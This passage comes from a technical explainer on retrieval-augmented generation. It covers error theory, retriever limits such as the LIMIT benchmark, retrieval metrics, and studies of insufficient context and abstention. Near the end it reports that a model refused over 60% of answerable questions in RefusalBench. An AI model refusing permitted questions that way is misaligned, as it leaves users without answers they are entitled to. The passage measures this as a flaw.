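### Errors that no passage repairs

The remark about miscalculation concerns a different kind of failure, in which the model has the information it needs. Suppose the search works and the prompt contains the 2026 policy. The employee asks when a leave that starts on March 3 will end. The policy gives the length of the leave, 16 weeks, but not the end date. The model has to count forward to June 23, and better search won't keep it from miscounting.

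Some evidence from medicine suggests that such errors can make up a large share of those that remain. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians who audited the models' remaining errors traced 64–72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning. One temporal error would be treating a symptom as a side effect of a drug that the patient started only later.

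This figure is a share of the remaining errors, so it doesn't measure how often a model makes this kind of error. Retrieval can still help with some of these cases, because a passage that states the conclusion outright ("leave that starts on March 3 ends on June 23") removes the need for reasoning. But few collections contain such a passage for each employee or patient, so a calculator or a second check of the reasoning is a more natural remedy than another document.

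### What the account leaves out

The OpenAI account does not model a retriever, so it does not include the chance that a search finds the right passage or the chance that it finds a misleading one.

The preprint states that its error analysis covers models with search and retrieval, which is formally correct because the general theorem allows for prompts, and a prompt can contain retrieved passages. But calculating an error rate from the theorem requires knowing the calibration gap δ and how often the model misjudges whether an answer is valid when it has the passages. Kalai and colleagues measured neither for a RAG system. When a passage makes the valid answer easy to recognize, the misclassification rate may be close to zero, and the theorem then doesn't imply that the model will make any errors. The bounds are also mainly informative about base models, since later training doesn't necessarily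 keep δ small.

The result about facts that appear only once carries over to retrieval even less well. It assumes that the right answer is random and can't be worked out from the question, but a useful retrieved passage states the answer. So if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, that is no reason to expect a RAG system to get 20% of birthdays wrong.

The account also counts false statements rather than unsupported ones. Kalai and colleagues say their bound also covers text not grounded in the training data or the prompt, because they assume the training data are true, and a false statement can't be grounded in true ones. That argument fails when the prompt contains an outdated passage such as the 2023 policy, because "12 weeks" is then both false and grounded in that passage.

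Finally, the account omits context that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a question about phones that the user meant to be about landlines. In the firm, the person asking may be a contractor, for whom "16 weeks" would be wrong even though the question, the passage and the answer are consistent with one another.

### When retrieved text helps and when it misleads

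*A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) models retrieval mathematically. It treats the choice of each token as combining the influence of the retrieved passages with what the model would have generated without them.

They assume that a model works as if it first inferred a hidden "concept" behind the text, roughly its topic and manner, and then wrote in line with it. In their model, a chain of unobserved states produces the visible words (a hidden Markov model), every token has at least some minimum probability, and clear markers separate the passages. The passages share one concept, z\*, and the model's own knowledge supplies many others, each written z. The balance between the two sources then depends on a difference:

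benefit − harm = KL(passages ‖ model under z) − KL(passages ‖ model under z\*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution predicts text that comes from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The first term is large when the passages contain content the model would not have expected from its own knowledge, which Xu and colleagues interpret as new information. The second is large when the model still predicts the passages badly after adopting their concept, which the researchers interpret as resistance from knowledge that the passages contradict.

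Nobody can observe the concepts, so the main result uses next-token probabilities, which can be measured. The benefit of retrieval outweighs the harm if the model's probabilities with retrieval are closer to those of the passages than to those of the same model without retrieval. Otherwise, the harm is greater. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the result is a rule of thumb supported by theory, not a guarantee.

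To test the rule, Xu and colleagues collected cases in which the model predicted the next token correctly only with retrieval or only without it, then used the rule to predict which. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, the rule scored between 0.58 and 0.82 across three models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets. It beat the best alternative every time, by 0.003 to 0.07, so the results do support the rule, but modestly.

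The parental leave example shows a deeper limit of the formula, which has no term for whether a passage is true. The generator never saw the firm's policies in training, so it learned nothing that contradicts the 2023 passage. The first term is therefore large, the second is small, and the rule favors "12 weeks". Xu and colleagues justify calling the first term a benefit by considering a passage that matches the truth, which the old policy does not. Their theory is therefore most useful where a passage contradicts something the model learned in training, and least useful for private or recent facts, which are a common reason to add retrieval.

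### Why more retrieved examples can stop helping

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, study a much simpler task, for which they can calculate the error. The model has to predict a number that is a weighted sum of *d* features plus random noise. The prompt contains *m* worked examples drawn at random and *n* retrieved examples close to the query. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that language models use to combine parts of a prompt. Its training prompts contained only randomly drawn examples. All the quantities follow normal distributions.

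When the retrieved examples are very close to the query, the expected squared error is at most of the order of:

σ² + dmσ²/(m + n)² + d²nσ_r²/(m + n)² + B × [d/m + d²n²/(m + n)²]

Here σ² is the noise in the ordinary examples, σ_r² is the noise in the retrieved ones, and B is the sum of the squared weights in the true relation. As *n* grows, the second and third terms shrink toward zero because noise averages out, while the final one grows and levels off near B × d². Guo and colleagues conclude that retrieval has a limit that more examples can't raise. The best number of retrieved examples hardly depends on *m*, and the gain from using it shrinks in proportion to 1/m².

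An extreme case shows where the ceiling comes from. Suppose every retrieved example is identical to the query and has no noise, so each one contains the right answer. The model still gets the answer wrong because it learned to combine examples that point in all directions, and these all point the same way. With enough of them, it predicts roughly *d* times the right value.

*Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024) reports a more optimistic result that fits this reading. It analyzes a similar model optimized for prompts made of retrieved examples. In this model, retrieval has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by α²d + 1, where α is their similarity to the query on a scale up to 1 and d is the number of features. With 100 features and a similarity of 0.5, the factor is 26, so ten retrieved examples have the same effect as 260 random ones. The two analyses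 model retrieval somewhat differently, but the contrast suggests that the ceiling is specific to models that haven't been adapted to retrieval.

Guo and colleagues also consider the case where examples get noisier with distance from the query. If that distance increases quickly enough down the list of results, even the noise terms in the bound grow without limit as the system adds more examples.

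Weighted sums are very different from questions about parental leave, and Guo and colleagues name the restriction to linear problems as a limitation. They also tested two language models built for retrieval, Atlas and RAVEN, on 1,000 questions from each of two standard sets. When they retrieved other questions with their answers, accuracy rose at first and then fell, after about 20 examples on one set and 10 on the other. When they retrieved passages from Wikipedia, which is closer to ordinary RAG, accuracy rose slowly but steadily up to 40 passages.

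Their explanation is that Wikipedia is so large that even the fortieth passage retrieved tends to be relevant. If so, these results understate the risk for a firm with four pages about employee leave, since a search for 40 passages would soon run out of useful ones.

### Finding the passage and using it

The broadest treatment is by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, who derive a minimum for the chance of failure:

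P(failure) ≥ 1 − P(needed passage retrieved) × P(model attends to it)

The second probability must apply only to cases where the search has found the passage. If the search finds the 2026 policy 80% of the time and the model then attends to it 90% of the time, both happen in 72% of cases, and the system fails in at least 28%. The actual failure rate may be higher, because a model can attend to a passage and misread it.

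The bound assumes that the answer depends on one particular passage. This is reasonable for questions about a firm's leave policy but not for general knowledge. Lewis and colleagues' system was sometimes right when no retrieved passage contained the answer, which would be impossible under this formula. The formula works better as a bound on grounded answers than on correct ones. It is then close to a definition, since an answer can't be grounded in a passage that the model never received or used.

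The bound is still useful for thinking about how much to retrieve. A prompt has limited room, and Mohsin and colleagues describe a trade-off between relevance and coverage. Suppose that retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 raises the first probability from 0.8 to 0.95 but lowers the second from 0.9 to 0.7, because the policy is now one text among many. The product falls from 0.72 to about 0.67, so the system as a whole gets worse even though the search has improved.

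Mohsin and colleagues go further and argue that the attention mechanism guarantees that irrelevant text can distract a model. Attention gives every token in the prompt some positive weight, and small differences in how well tokens match the question can produce large differences in weight. But these differences can also limit distraction. If a distractor's token scores 5 points lower than a relevant one, it gets less than 1% of the relevant token's weight. The argument therefore shows how distraction can happen but doesn't establish a minimum for how often it does.

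For conflicts between memory and passages, they describe the model as choosing the answer with the highest combined score:

score = λ × (score from memory) + (1 − λ) × (score from passages)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the model relies on its memory for this question. It emerges from training that rewards likely text rather than being set by a developer, and it varies with how familiar the subject is and how the prompt is worded. In *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, Biau and Boyer derive the best value of λ for each query in a simplified statistical model.

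For the employee's question, even the best balance would not be enough. The model has no memory of the firm's policies, so it should rely almost entirely on the passages, with λ near zero. It would then rely on the 2023 policy as readily as the 2026 one. When both are in the prompt, λ can't help the model choose between them, because it only weighs memory against the passages as a group.

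## Tests of retrievers: why the wrong passages come back

A retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, but a similar passage may not answer it. A retriever that returns the 2023 leave policy and a blog post instead of the 2026 policy is therefore working as designed.

### What similarity misses

Developers usually train an encoder on questions paired with passages that answer them, rewarding it for scoring the right passage above a set of others. The encoder therefore learns to match more than shared words, and may well place "How long can I stay home with a newborn?" near a policy on parental leave. But if the other passages in training are about different subjects, the encoder can pick the right one by recognizing the subject alone. Training then does little to teach it to distinguish a passage that answers the question from one that is only on the same subject.

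The system computes each passage's embedding in advance, so a single vector has to serve every question the passage might answer. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) calls this the single-vector bottleneck. A passage can score high because it is related to the question overall, even when a small detail doesn't match, such as the year of a leave policy.

Outdated versions of a document are hard to keep out of the results. Adding "2026" to the question helps less than one might expect, because the encoder compresses the year along with all the other words. A keyword search treats the year as a separate word, but it would also match a 2023 passage that promises a review in 2026. The collection also keeps changing. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for whole RAG systems, simulates growing collections, revised documents and the removal of stale entries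 as ordinary operating conditions.

Retrievers also confuse similar entities, as with the firm's pages for employees and contractors. Legal collections are especially prone to this because contracts reuse standard clauses. A question about the termination clause in one agreement can retrieve a nearly identical clause from another, with only the names changed. Some entities are also harder to retrieve than others. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes "blind spots", entities that common retrievers systematically miss, and finds that a small classifier can predict which entities these are.

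Negation can change an answer completely while barely changing the text. "Which staff get parental leave?" and "Which staff do not get parental leave?" differ only by the words "do not", so the same passages will probably score well for both. Keyword search is unlikely to help, since it gives common words such as "not" very little weight.

Other failures start when the system splits documents into passages. A passage can lose the heading that gave its year, as the 2023 policy did, or a rule can be separated from its exception. If "Employees receive 16 weeks" ends one passage and "This does not apply in the first six months of employment" begins the next, the second passage doesn't mention leave, so the retriever may not return it for a question about leave.

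Longer passages avoid some of these cuts but tend to mix subjects. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that lengthening texts by repeating their content made their embeddings only somewhat more alike. Joining different texts together made the embeddings much more alike, and so harder for a search to tell apart. A page that covers parental leave, parking and expenses will have an embedding that represents none of them well.

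Some questions need several documents, and one search may be unable to find them all. Suppose someone asks how much leave staff get at the firm's newest office. One page says that the newest office is in Dublin, and another gives the leave policy for Dublin. The question doesn't mention Dublin, so nothing in it identifies the second page. In *SoK*, a review of systems that search repeatedly, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) write that a single search cannot resolve this dependency.

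Finally, the answer may not be in the collection. A retriever that returns the five nearest passages will return five for a question about the 2027 policy even if that policy hasn't been written yet. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests on five sets of questions, 13% of questions had no relevant passage among the top 25. It is hard to tell from the results alone whether the answer is missing from the collection or ranked below the top 25.

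### Why the number of dimensions matters

Better training might reduce many of these errors. There is also a mathematical limit on which groups of passages a search can return together, and its severity depends on the embedding's dimension (the number of entries it has).

Suppose each embedding has only two entries and a length of 1, so that the question and every passage are points on a circle. The retriever returns the two passages nearest the question. If the firm's four pages lie around the circle in the order 2026 policy, 2023 policy, contractors' page, blog post, the two nearest pages are always neighbors. No question can bring back the 2026 policy together with the contractors' page, because they are on opposite sides, yet someone who wants to compare employees with contractors needs that pair. Rearranging the pages only changes which pairs are impossible. Four pages form six pairs,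 and a circle allows at most four of them. With three entries per embedding, the pages can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and all six pairs become possible.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a general version. There are *n* passages, and for every group of *k* passages some question must return exactly that group. The scores must also leave a clear gap, so that the worst-scoring passage in the group beats the best one outside it by at least 2γ. If all embeddings have length 1, the dimension *d* must satisfy:

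d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of *k* passages that can be chosen from *n*. The proof takes one question for each group. Any two of these questions must rank some pair of passages in opposite orders, each time with the full gap, so their embeddings are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the embeddings therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of a small one, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d questions, and the same limit applies to the groups.

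With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a collection of a million passages needs at least 12 dimensions for all pairs of passages, 52 for all groups of ten and 425 for all groups of 100. The largest embeddings used in research have more than enough dimensions to meet these minimums, at around 4,096, but a real encoder may need far more than the minimum.

Weller and colleagues tested the limits of embeddings without using any text. They gave a program the right answers, let it adjust the numbers in each embedding freely, and added documents until it could no longer make every pair of documents retrievable. It failed at about 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 36 with 10 dimensions and 626 with 45. A curve fitted to these results suggests a limit of 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

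Those last figures are not very reliable, because they extrapolate a curve nearly a hundredfold beyond its data. They also depend on how the program adjusts the numbers. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) succeeded in much smaller dimensions with a different training objective.

### The LIMIT test

To test real retrievers, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short documents about invented people and what they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents contain the answer. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the questions use nearly every pair. A smaller version of the test contains only these 46 documents.

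The table shows recall, the percentage of relevant documents that the search returned. Recall@10 counts only the first ten results. The last six rows are ordinary retrievers that use one embedding per text, at full dimension.

| | 46 documents: recall@10 | 50,000 documents: recall@2 | 50,000 documents: recall@10 | 50,000 documents: recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 100.0 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
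| GTE-ModernColBERT (one embedding per token) | 97.6 | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever | 90.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 75.4 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embed | 72.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 68.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 54.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 52.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

Even the best of these six retrievers found fewer than one in five of the right documents in its first 100 results. The task itself is easy. When Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, it answered every question correctly. It could compare each question with the words of each document, which a retriever with precomputed embeddings can't do.

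The two versions of LIMIT also provide a controlled test of how collection size affects retrieval. They have the same questions and right answers, but the larger version adds almost 50,000 documents of the same form. Promptriever's recall@10 falls from 90.0% to 6.8%, and Gemini Embed's from 72.4% to 3.5%. Keyword search drops only from 100% to 90.4%. The small version inflates every retriever's score, since ten documents picked at random from its 46 would already give a recall of 22%, but that explains only part of the fall.

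The added documents are unusually hard for a retriever to distinguish from the right ones because they follow the same pattern. A firm with 50,000 pages on many subjects would probably see a smaller drop, but one with 50,000 nearly identical contracts might not. The direction of the effect agrees with earlier research cited in *With Argus Eyes*, in which false matches accumulated as collections grew, faster for embeddings than for keyword-style representations.

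Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the low scores. Weller and colleagues trained a retriever on similar questions about other things people like, and its recall@10 on the full test never rose above 2.8%. Training on the test questions themselves raised it to as much as 99.8%, but that shows only that the model could memorize them.

LIMIT is also close to ideal for keyword search. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight, and in LIMIT the right documents use the same name as the question for the thing it asks about. When Weller and colleagues replaced these names with synonyms in the small version, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embed. Most of the embedding models then did better than BM25. An employee's question about "time off for a new baby" is more like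 the synonym test than the original one.

### Is the dimension to blame?

In the paper, the freely adjusted embeddings needed only 12 dimensions to make every pair of the 46 documents retrievable, yet models with up to 4,096 dimensions failed on the same documents. This counts against a simple lack of dimensions as the explanation, since the models had more than enough and their embeddings made poor use of them.

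Several replies in 2026 developed this point. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues observe in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (2026) that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve every group of *k* documents, however large the collection, so five dimensions are enough for the pairs in LIMIT. Wang, Yin and colleagues likewise prove in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (2026) that the minimum number of dimensions depends on *k* and not on the number of documents.

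These results do not contradict Weller and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem requires a gap between the scores of right and wrong documents and these results don't. Without a gap, the right documents may score higher by so little that rounding the numbers would reverse the order. For this reason, Weller and colleagues added the gap when they revised their paper, after using a bound without one in the first version.

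Even when a gap is required, the dimension needed grows slowly with the number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues show that the widest possible gap needs a dimension proportional to k × log(n/k). For a small *k*, going from a million documents to a billion therefore raises the requirement by only about half. In their view, this explains why embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions work on enormous collections.

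Wang and colleagues also calculate that in a large collection the gap can't exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions the embeddings have, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible once k is above 25. The figure of 425 dimensions for groups of 100 is still a valid minimum, but no number of dimensions would be enough, so it is little help in deciding whether embeddings should be larger.

If the embedding dimension isn't the main obstacle, the query encoder may be. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known answers to search for an embedding of each question that would rank the right documents first. These embeddings gave recall above 95% on nearly all the datasets. Real encoders' embeddings of the same questions rarely reached 50% and often stayed below 25%.

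The 95% is a generous upper limit, because it shows only that a suitable point exists, not that an encoder could find it from the question's wording. Still, the gap is very large, and extra training did not close it. On BRIGHT, where matching questions with documents takes reasoning, the larger of two trained encoders reached a recall of 98% on its training questions and 25% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a different training setup might do better.

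They also prove that learning can, in principle, be the obstacle. In their artificial task, adding a single keyword can completely change which documents are right. A small network could solve this task perfectly, but a learner that sees the training data only through averages would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. A learner that examines individual examples can solve it quickly, so the proof shows that such a barrier can exist but does not show that it caused the scores on real data.

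VentureBeat's coverage of the LIMIT study gave developers a rule of thumb that a system is clearly hitting the geometric limit if it keeps returning only one of several relevant documents. After the replies to the study, that diagnosis looks doubtful, because an encoder that puts the question in the wrong place can cause the same symptom. Larger embeddings would not necessarily fix that problem.

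Retrievers that keep one embedding per token have improved most on LIMIT. *No More K-means* (2026) reports a recall@100 of 98.1% for a new method of this kind, higher than keyword search achieved in the original test. In Wikum and colleagues' experiment, GTE-ModernColBERT found 99.8% of the right documents for new questions after training on LIMIT questions, while a single-embedding model with the same kind of training found 6.8%.

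This advantage has theoretical support. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct questions and documents for which single embeddings would have to be exponentially large, while sets of embeddings can stay much smaller. However, the sets take more storage, since a 100-word passage needs more than 100 embeddings instead of one. *EigenLI* (2026) describes storing and indexing them as a remaining concern.

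LIMIT matters little for many RAG questions. The employee needs only one passage, while the theorem is about returning every possible group of documents. In Natural Questions, a standard set of real search questions, no two documents are relevant to the same question, so the test contains no such groups. The limit matters more for requests to compare or list things, such as "Which of our policies mention adoption?" General leaderboards don't reveal this weakness. Of the six embedding models, Qwen3 Embed had the highest score on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, but the second-lowest recall@100 on LIMIT.

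### How to score a search

Suppose the employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the firm gives in 2026 and at what pay. Two passages in the collection are relevant, one about the weeks and one about the pay. The retriever returns five passages, including the one about the weeks in third place but not the one about the pay.

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | Share of the five returned passages that are relevant | 1/5 = 0.2 |
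| Recall@5 | Share of all relevant passages that are among the five | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Context precision (RAGAS) | Precision at each position that holds a relevant passage, averaged over those positions | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| nDCG@5 | Credit for relevant passages, discounted by position, as a share of the best possible credit | 0.5/1.63 = 0.31 |

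The last measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives each relevant passage a credit of 1/log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The retriever scored 0.5. A perfect ranking, with the two relevant passages first and second, would have scored 1.63.

Context precision comes from RAGAS, a set of measures for RAG systems. *ragR* (2026), an implementation for the programming language R, describes it as using a language model as the judge. Here context precision equals the reciprocal rank because the search returned only one relevant passage. The missing passage about pay doesn't lower the score, so context precision has to be read together with a measure of recall. Mean average precision, an older, related measure, divides by the total number of relevant passages, including any the search missed, and would give 0.17.

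The definitions of even familiar metrics need checking. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) defines recall@k as the share of questions for which at least one relevant passage appears in the top *k*. By that definition, this search scores 1 instead of 0.5, although the employee would learn nothing about pay.

### How well the scores predict the answers

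All five measures treat irrelevant passages alike. In the example, the scores would be the same whether the other four passages were cafeteria menus, which a model would probably ignore, or outdated leave policies, which could mislead it. Trappolini and colleagues found that the accuracy of six language models was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the passages around the right one were strong distractors instead of weak ones.

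Reciprocal rank, context precision and nDCG also give higher scores when relevant passages appear near the top, which suits a person who reads from the top and stops when satisfied. A language model, however, receives all the passages at once. When Trappolini and colleagues moved the one relevant passage down the list, nDCG fell steadily, but the accuracy of the model they tested fell and then rose again as the passage neared the end.

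Researchers can measure how much this matters by correlating retrieval scores with answer quality. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

Salemi and Zamani (2024) test their own method, eRAG, in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. eRAG gives the generator one passage at a time and uses the quality of its answer as that passage's relevance score. They then compute nDCG and other measures from these scores. The table shows how nDCG correlated with the quality of the final answers on three sets of questions, for each way of deciding which passages were relevant. A keyword search supplied the passages.

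| Basis for relevance | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Judgment of a language model | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Passage contains the answer | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| eRAG | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The low figures for human labels may partly reflect how crude the labels were. They marked whole Wikipedia articles as relevant, and Salemi and Zamani applied them to every 100-word passage in an article, including passages unrelated to the question. The generator was also small, with 60 million parameters, and read 50 passages. eRAG has an advantage because it uses the same generator and correct answers as the final test.

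Trappolini and colleagues ran a similar comparison with larger models (3 to 70 billion parameters) and relevance labels for individual passages. For each question, they drew ten sets of five passages and ranked the resulting answers, with correct answers first, abstentions next and wrong answers last. They then checked whether a measure ranked the sets in the same order. nDCG's correlation with the answer ranking averaged 0.54, ranging from 0.24 to 0.75 depending on the model and the questions. Precision, which ignores position, did slightly better than nDCG in all 30 combinations of model and question set. This supports the suspicion that giving more credit to passages ranked higher suits human readers better than language models.

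Their own measure, UDCG, adds credit for relevant passages and subtracts some for distracting ones. It estimates how distracting an irrelevant passage is from the probability that the model, given only that passage, will answer rather than abstain. UDCG's correlation averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 for nDCG. Trappolini and colleagues describe this as a 36% improvement, but it is about 18%. A version that also learned weights for each position did no better overall.

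All of these correlations are probably stronger than they would be in ordinary use. Half of the sets contained no relevant passage, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the set contained one. Any measure that separates sets with a relevant passage from sets without one therefore gets part of the ranking right automatically.

eRAG, the clear winner in its own study, did worse than nDCG in every combination here, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44. Trappolini and colleagues blame its neglect of distractors and its way of scoring answers by shared words. Their test also gave no credit for answers from memory, which eRAG can mistake for evidence that a passage was useful. So a score that predicts answer quality for one generator and one definition of a good answer may not do so for another.

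In another experiment, Trappolini and colleagues created a perfect ranking by using the labels to put relevant passages ahead of all others. Given the top five passages, the models still answered 9% to 18% of questions wrongly. When the researchers filled the places not taken by relevant passages with the least distracting of the other passages, wrong answers fell to between 3% and 11%, although both selections would have scored the same on the standard measures.

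## Experiments with missing or irrelevant evidence

A RAG system's retrieval score doesn't show whether a wrong answer occurred because the prompt lacked the right one or because the model misused it. Trappolini and colleagues, for instance, found that 9% to 18% of answers were still wrong with perfect ranking. To separate the two failures, researchers have to check what each prompt contains or build the prompts themselves.

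### Relevant but insufficient passages

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, checked prompts for sufficient context. They define a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the retrieved text. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a live system can apply it too.

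In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that attributes such errors to mistyped addresses and moved pages is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient to answer the question.

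A sufficient passage can still be wrong. The undated passage from the 2023 policy gives a definite, plausible answer about parental leave, so it would probably count as sufficient. But a passage that leaves the answer ambiguous does not. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

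To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues needed an automatic rater, so they tested several methods against human labels for 115 question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93.0% of the labels when its prompt included one worked example and 87.0% when it didn't. Checking whether the context contained the reference answer matched 80.9%. The 93.0% figure corresponds to eight mistakes in 115 pairs, so the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower.

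The rater then labeled three standard question sets, with up to 6,000 tokens of context per question. It rated the context sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen web pages to support the answers, and for about 44% in HotpotQA. In Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts, it rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of questions, even though the passages come with the dataset. Missing evidence therefore partly explains low scores on Musique.

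### What models did without enough evidence

The human-labeled pairs allow the cleanest comparison between models. The table shows the percentage of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| | Sufficient (63 pairs): right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient (52 pairs): right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
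| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

All five models abstained on at least half of the insufficient pairs, but gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of them. They also made mistakes when the context was sufficient. Each percentage point represents about half a question, so the order of the models means little.

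On the three larger question sets, Joren and colleagues found that the big commercial models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from parametric memory. Others were lucky guesses, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In a third group, the passage supplied part of the necessary information and the model supplied the rest. For example, a passage named the actresses in a film but not their television roles, and the model supplied the role. Such answers are correct but not grounded. They are much rarer in the table above, probably because the team chose those questions to depend on their context.

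It is harder to tell whether a model does worse with insufficient passages than with none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure apparently covers a whole question set, while the second covers only the questions for which the search had failed, which are probably harder.

The models abstained on fewer questions with retrieval than without it. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues call this paradoxical, but Gemini's drop may be reasonable. Its 100% matches its result on FreshQA, where the context was sufficient for 77.4% of questions. A model that abstained exactly when the context was insufficient would abstain on 22.6% of them. Gemini's 18.6% is close to that, although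 it doesn't show whether Gemini abstained on the right questions.

The paper gives full results on the same questions with and without retrieval for one small model, Mistral 7B. Retrieval reduced the model's wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA. On Musique, right answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, and abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8%.

### Splitting the error rate

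The share of wrong answers depends on how often the context is sufficient and on how often the model errs in each case:

wrong = P(sufficient) × P(wrong | sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(wrong | insufficient)

Suppose the search finds passages with enough information to answer 70% of questions, and the model errs on 10% of these and on 50% of the rest. Then it answers 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22% of all questions wrongly. If better search raises the 70% to 90%, the error rate drops to 14%. If the search stays the same but the model abstains whenever the passages are insufficient, the error rate drops to 7% of all questions.

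Abstaining loses some correct answers, though it looks like the better option. If 30 of every 100 questions have insufficient evidence and the model would have answered 12 of them correctly, the user loses those 12 answers. The rater that judges sufficiency can also be wrong. If it misjudges 7% of cases of each kind, it would let through about two questions with insufficient evidence and block about five answerable ones. For such reasons, Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence instead of blocking every insufficient case.

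The estimate for better search assumes that the two error rates stay the same, but they may change if the firm reaches 90% by putting many more passages into each prompt.

How much insufficient context contributes to wrong answers depends on the model. On the human-labeled pairs, GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers with sufficient context and eight without it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave two and 19. If every context had been sufficient and each model's error rate on such cases had stayed the same, GPT-4o's overall share of wrong answers would have fallen only from 13.9% to 12.7%, though it would have abstained much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share would have fallen from 18.3% to 3.2%.

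Commercial products show both failures as well. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares such products. In a pilot test for the paper, one product had retrieved text containing the correct answer in a third of its failures, but still answered wrongly or abstained.

### Newer models and unanswerable questions

The models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models, including several from 2025. They started with 100 questions that leading models answered correctly, then altered the question or the text to create a flaw, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or an ambiguity. The models had to either answer or refuse by giving the code for the right reason. With one document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, the best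 model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 47.4%.

Those scores understate how often models decline, because refusing for the wrong reason counts as a failure. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. A firm that looked only at missed refusals could choose an assistant that refuses most of the questions it should answer.

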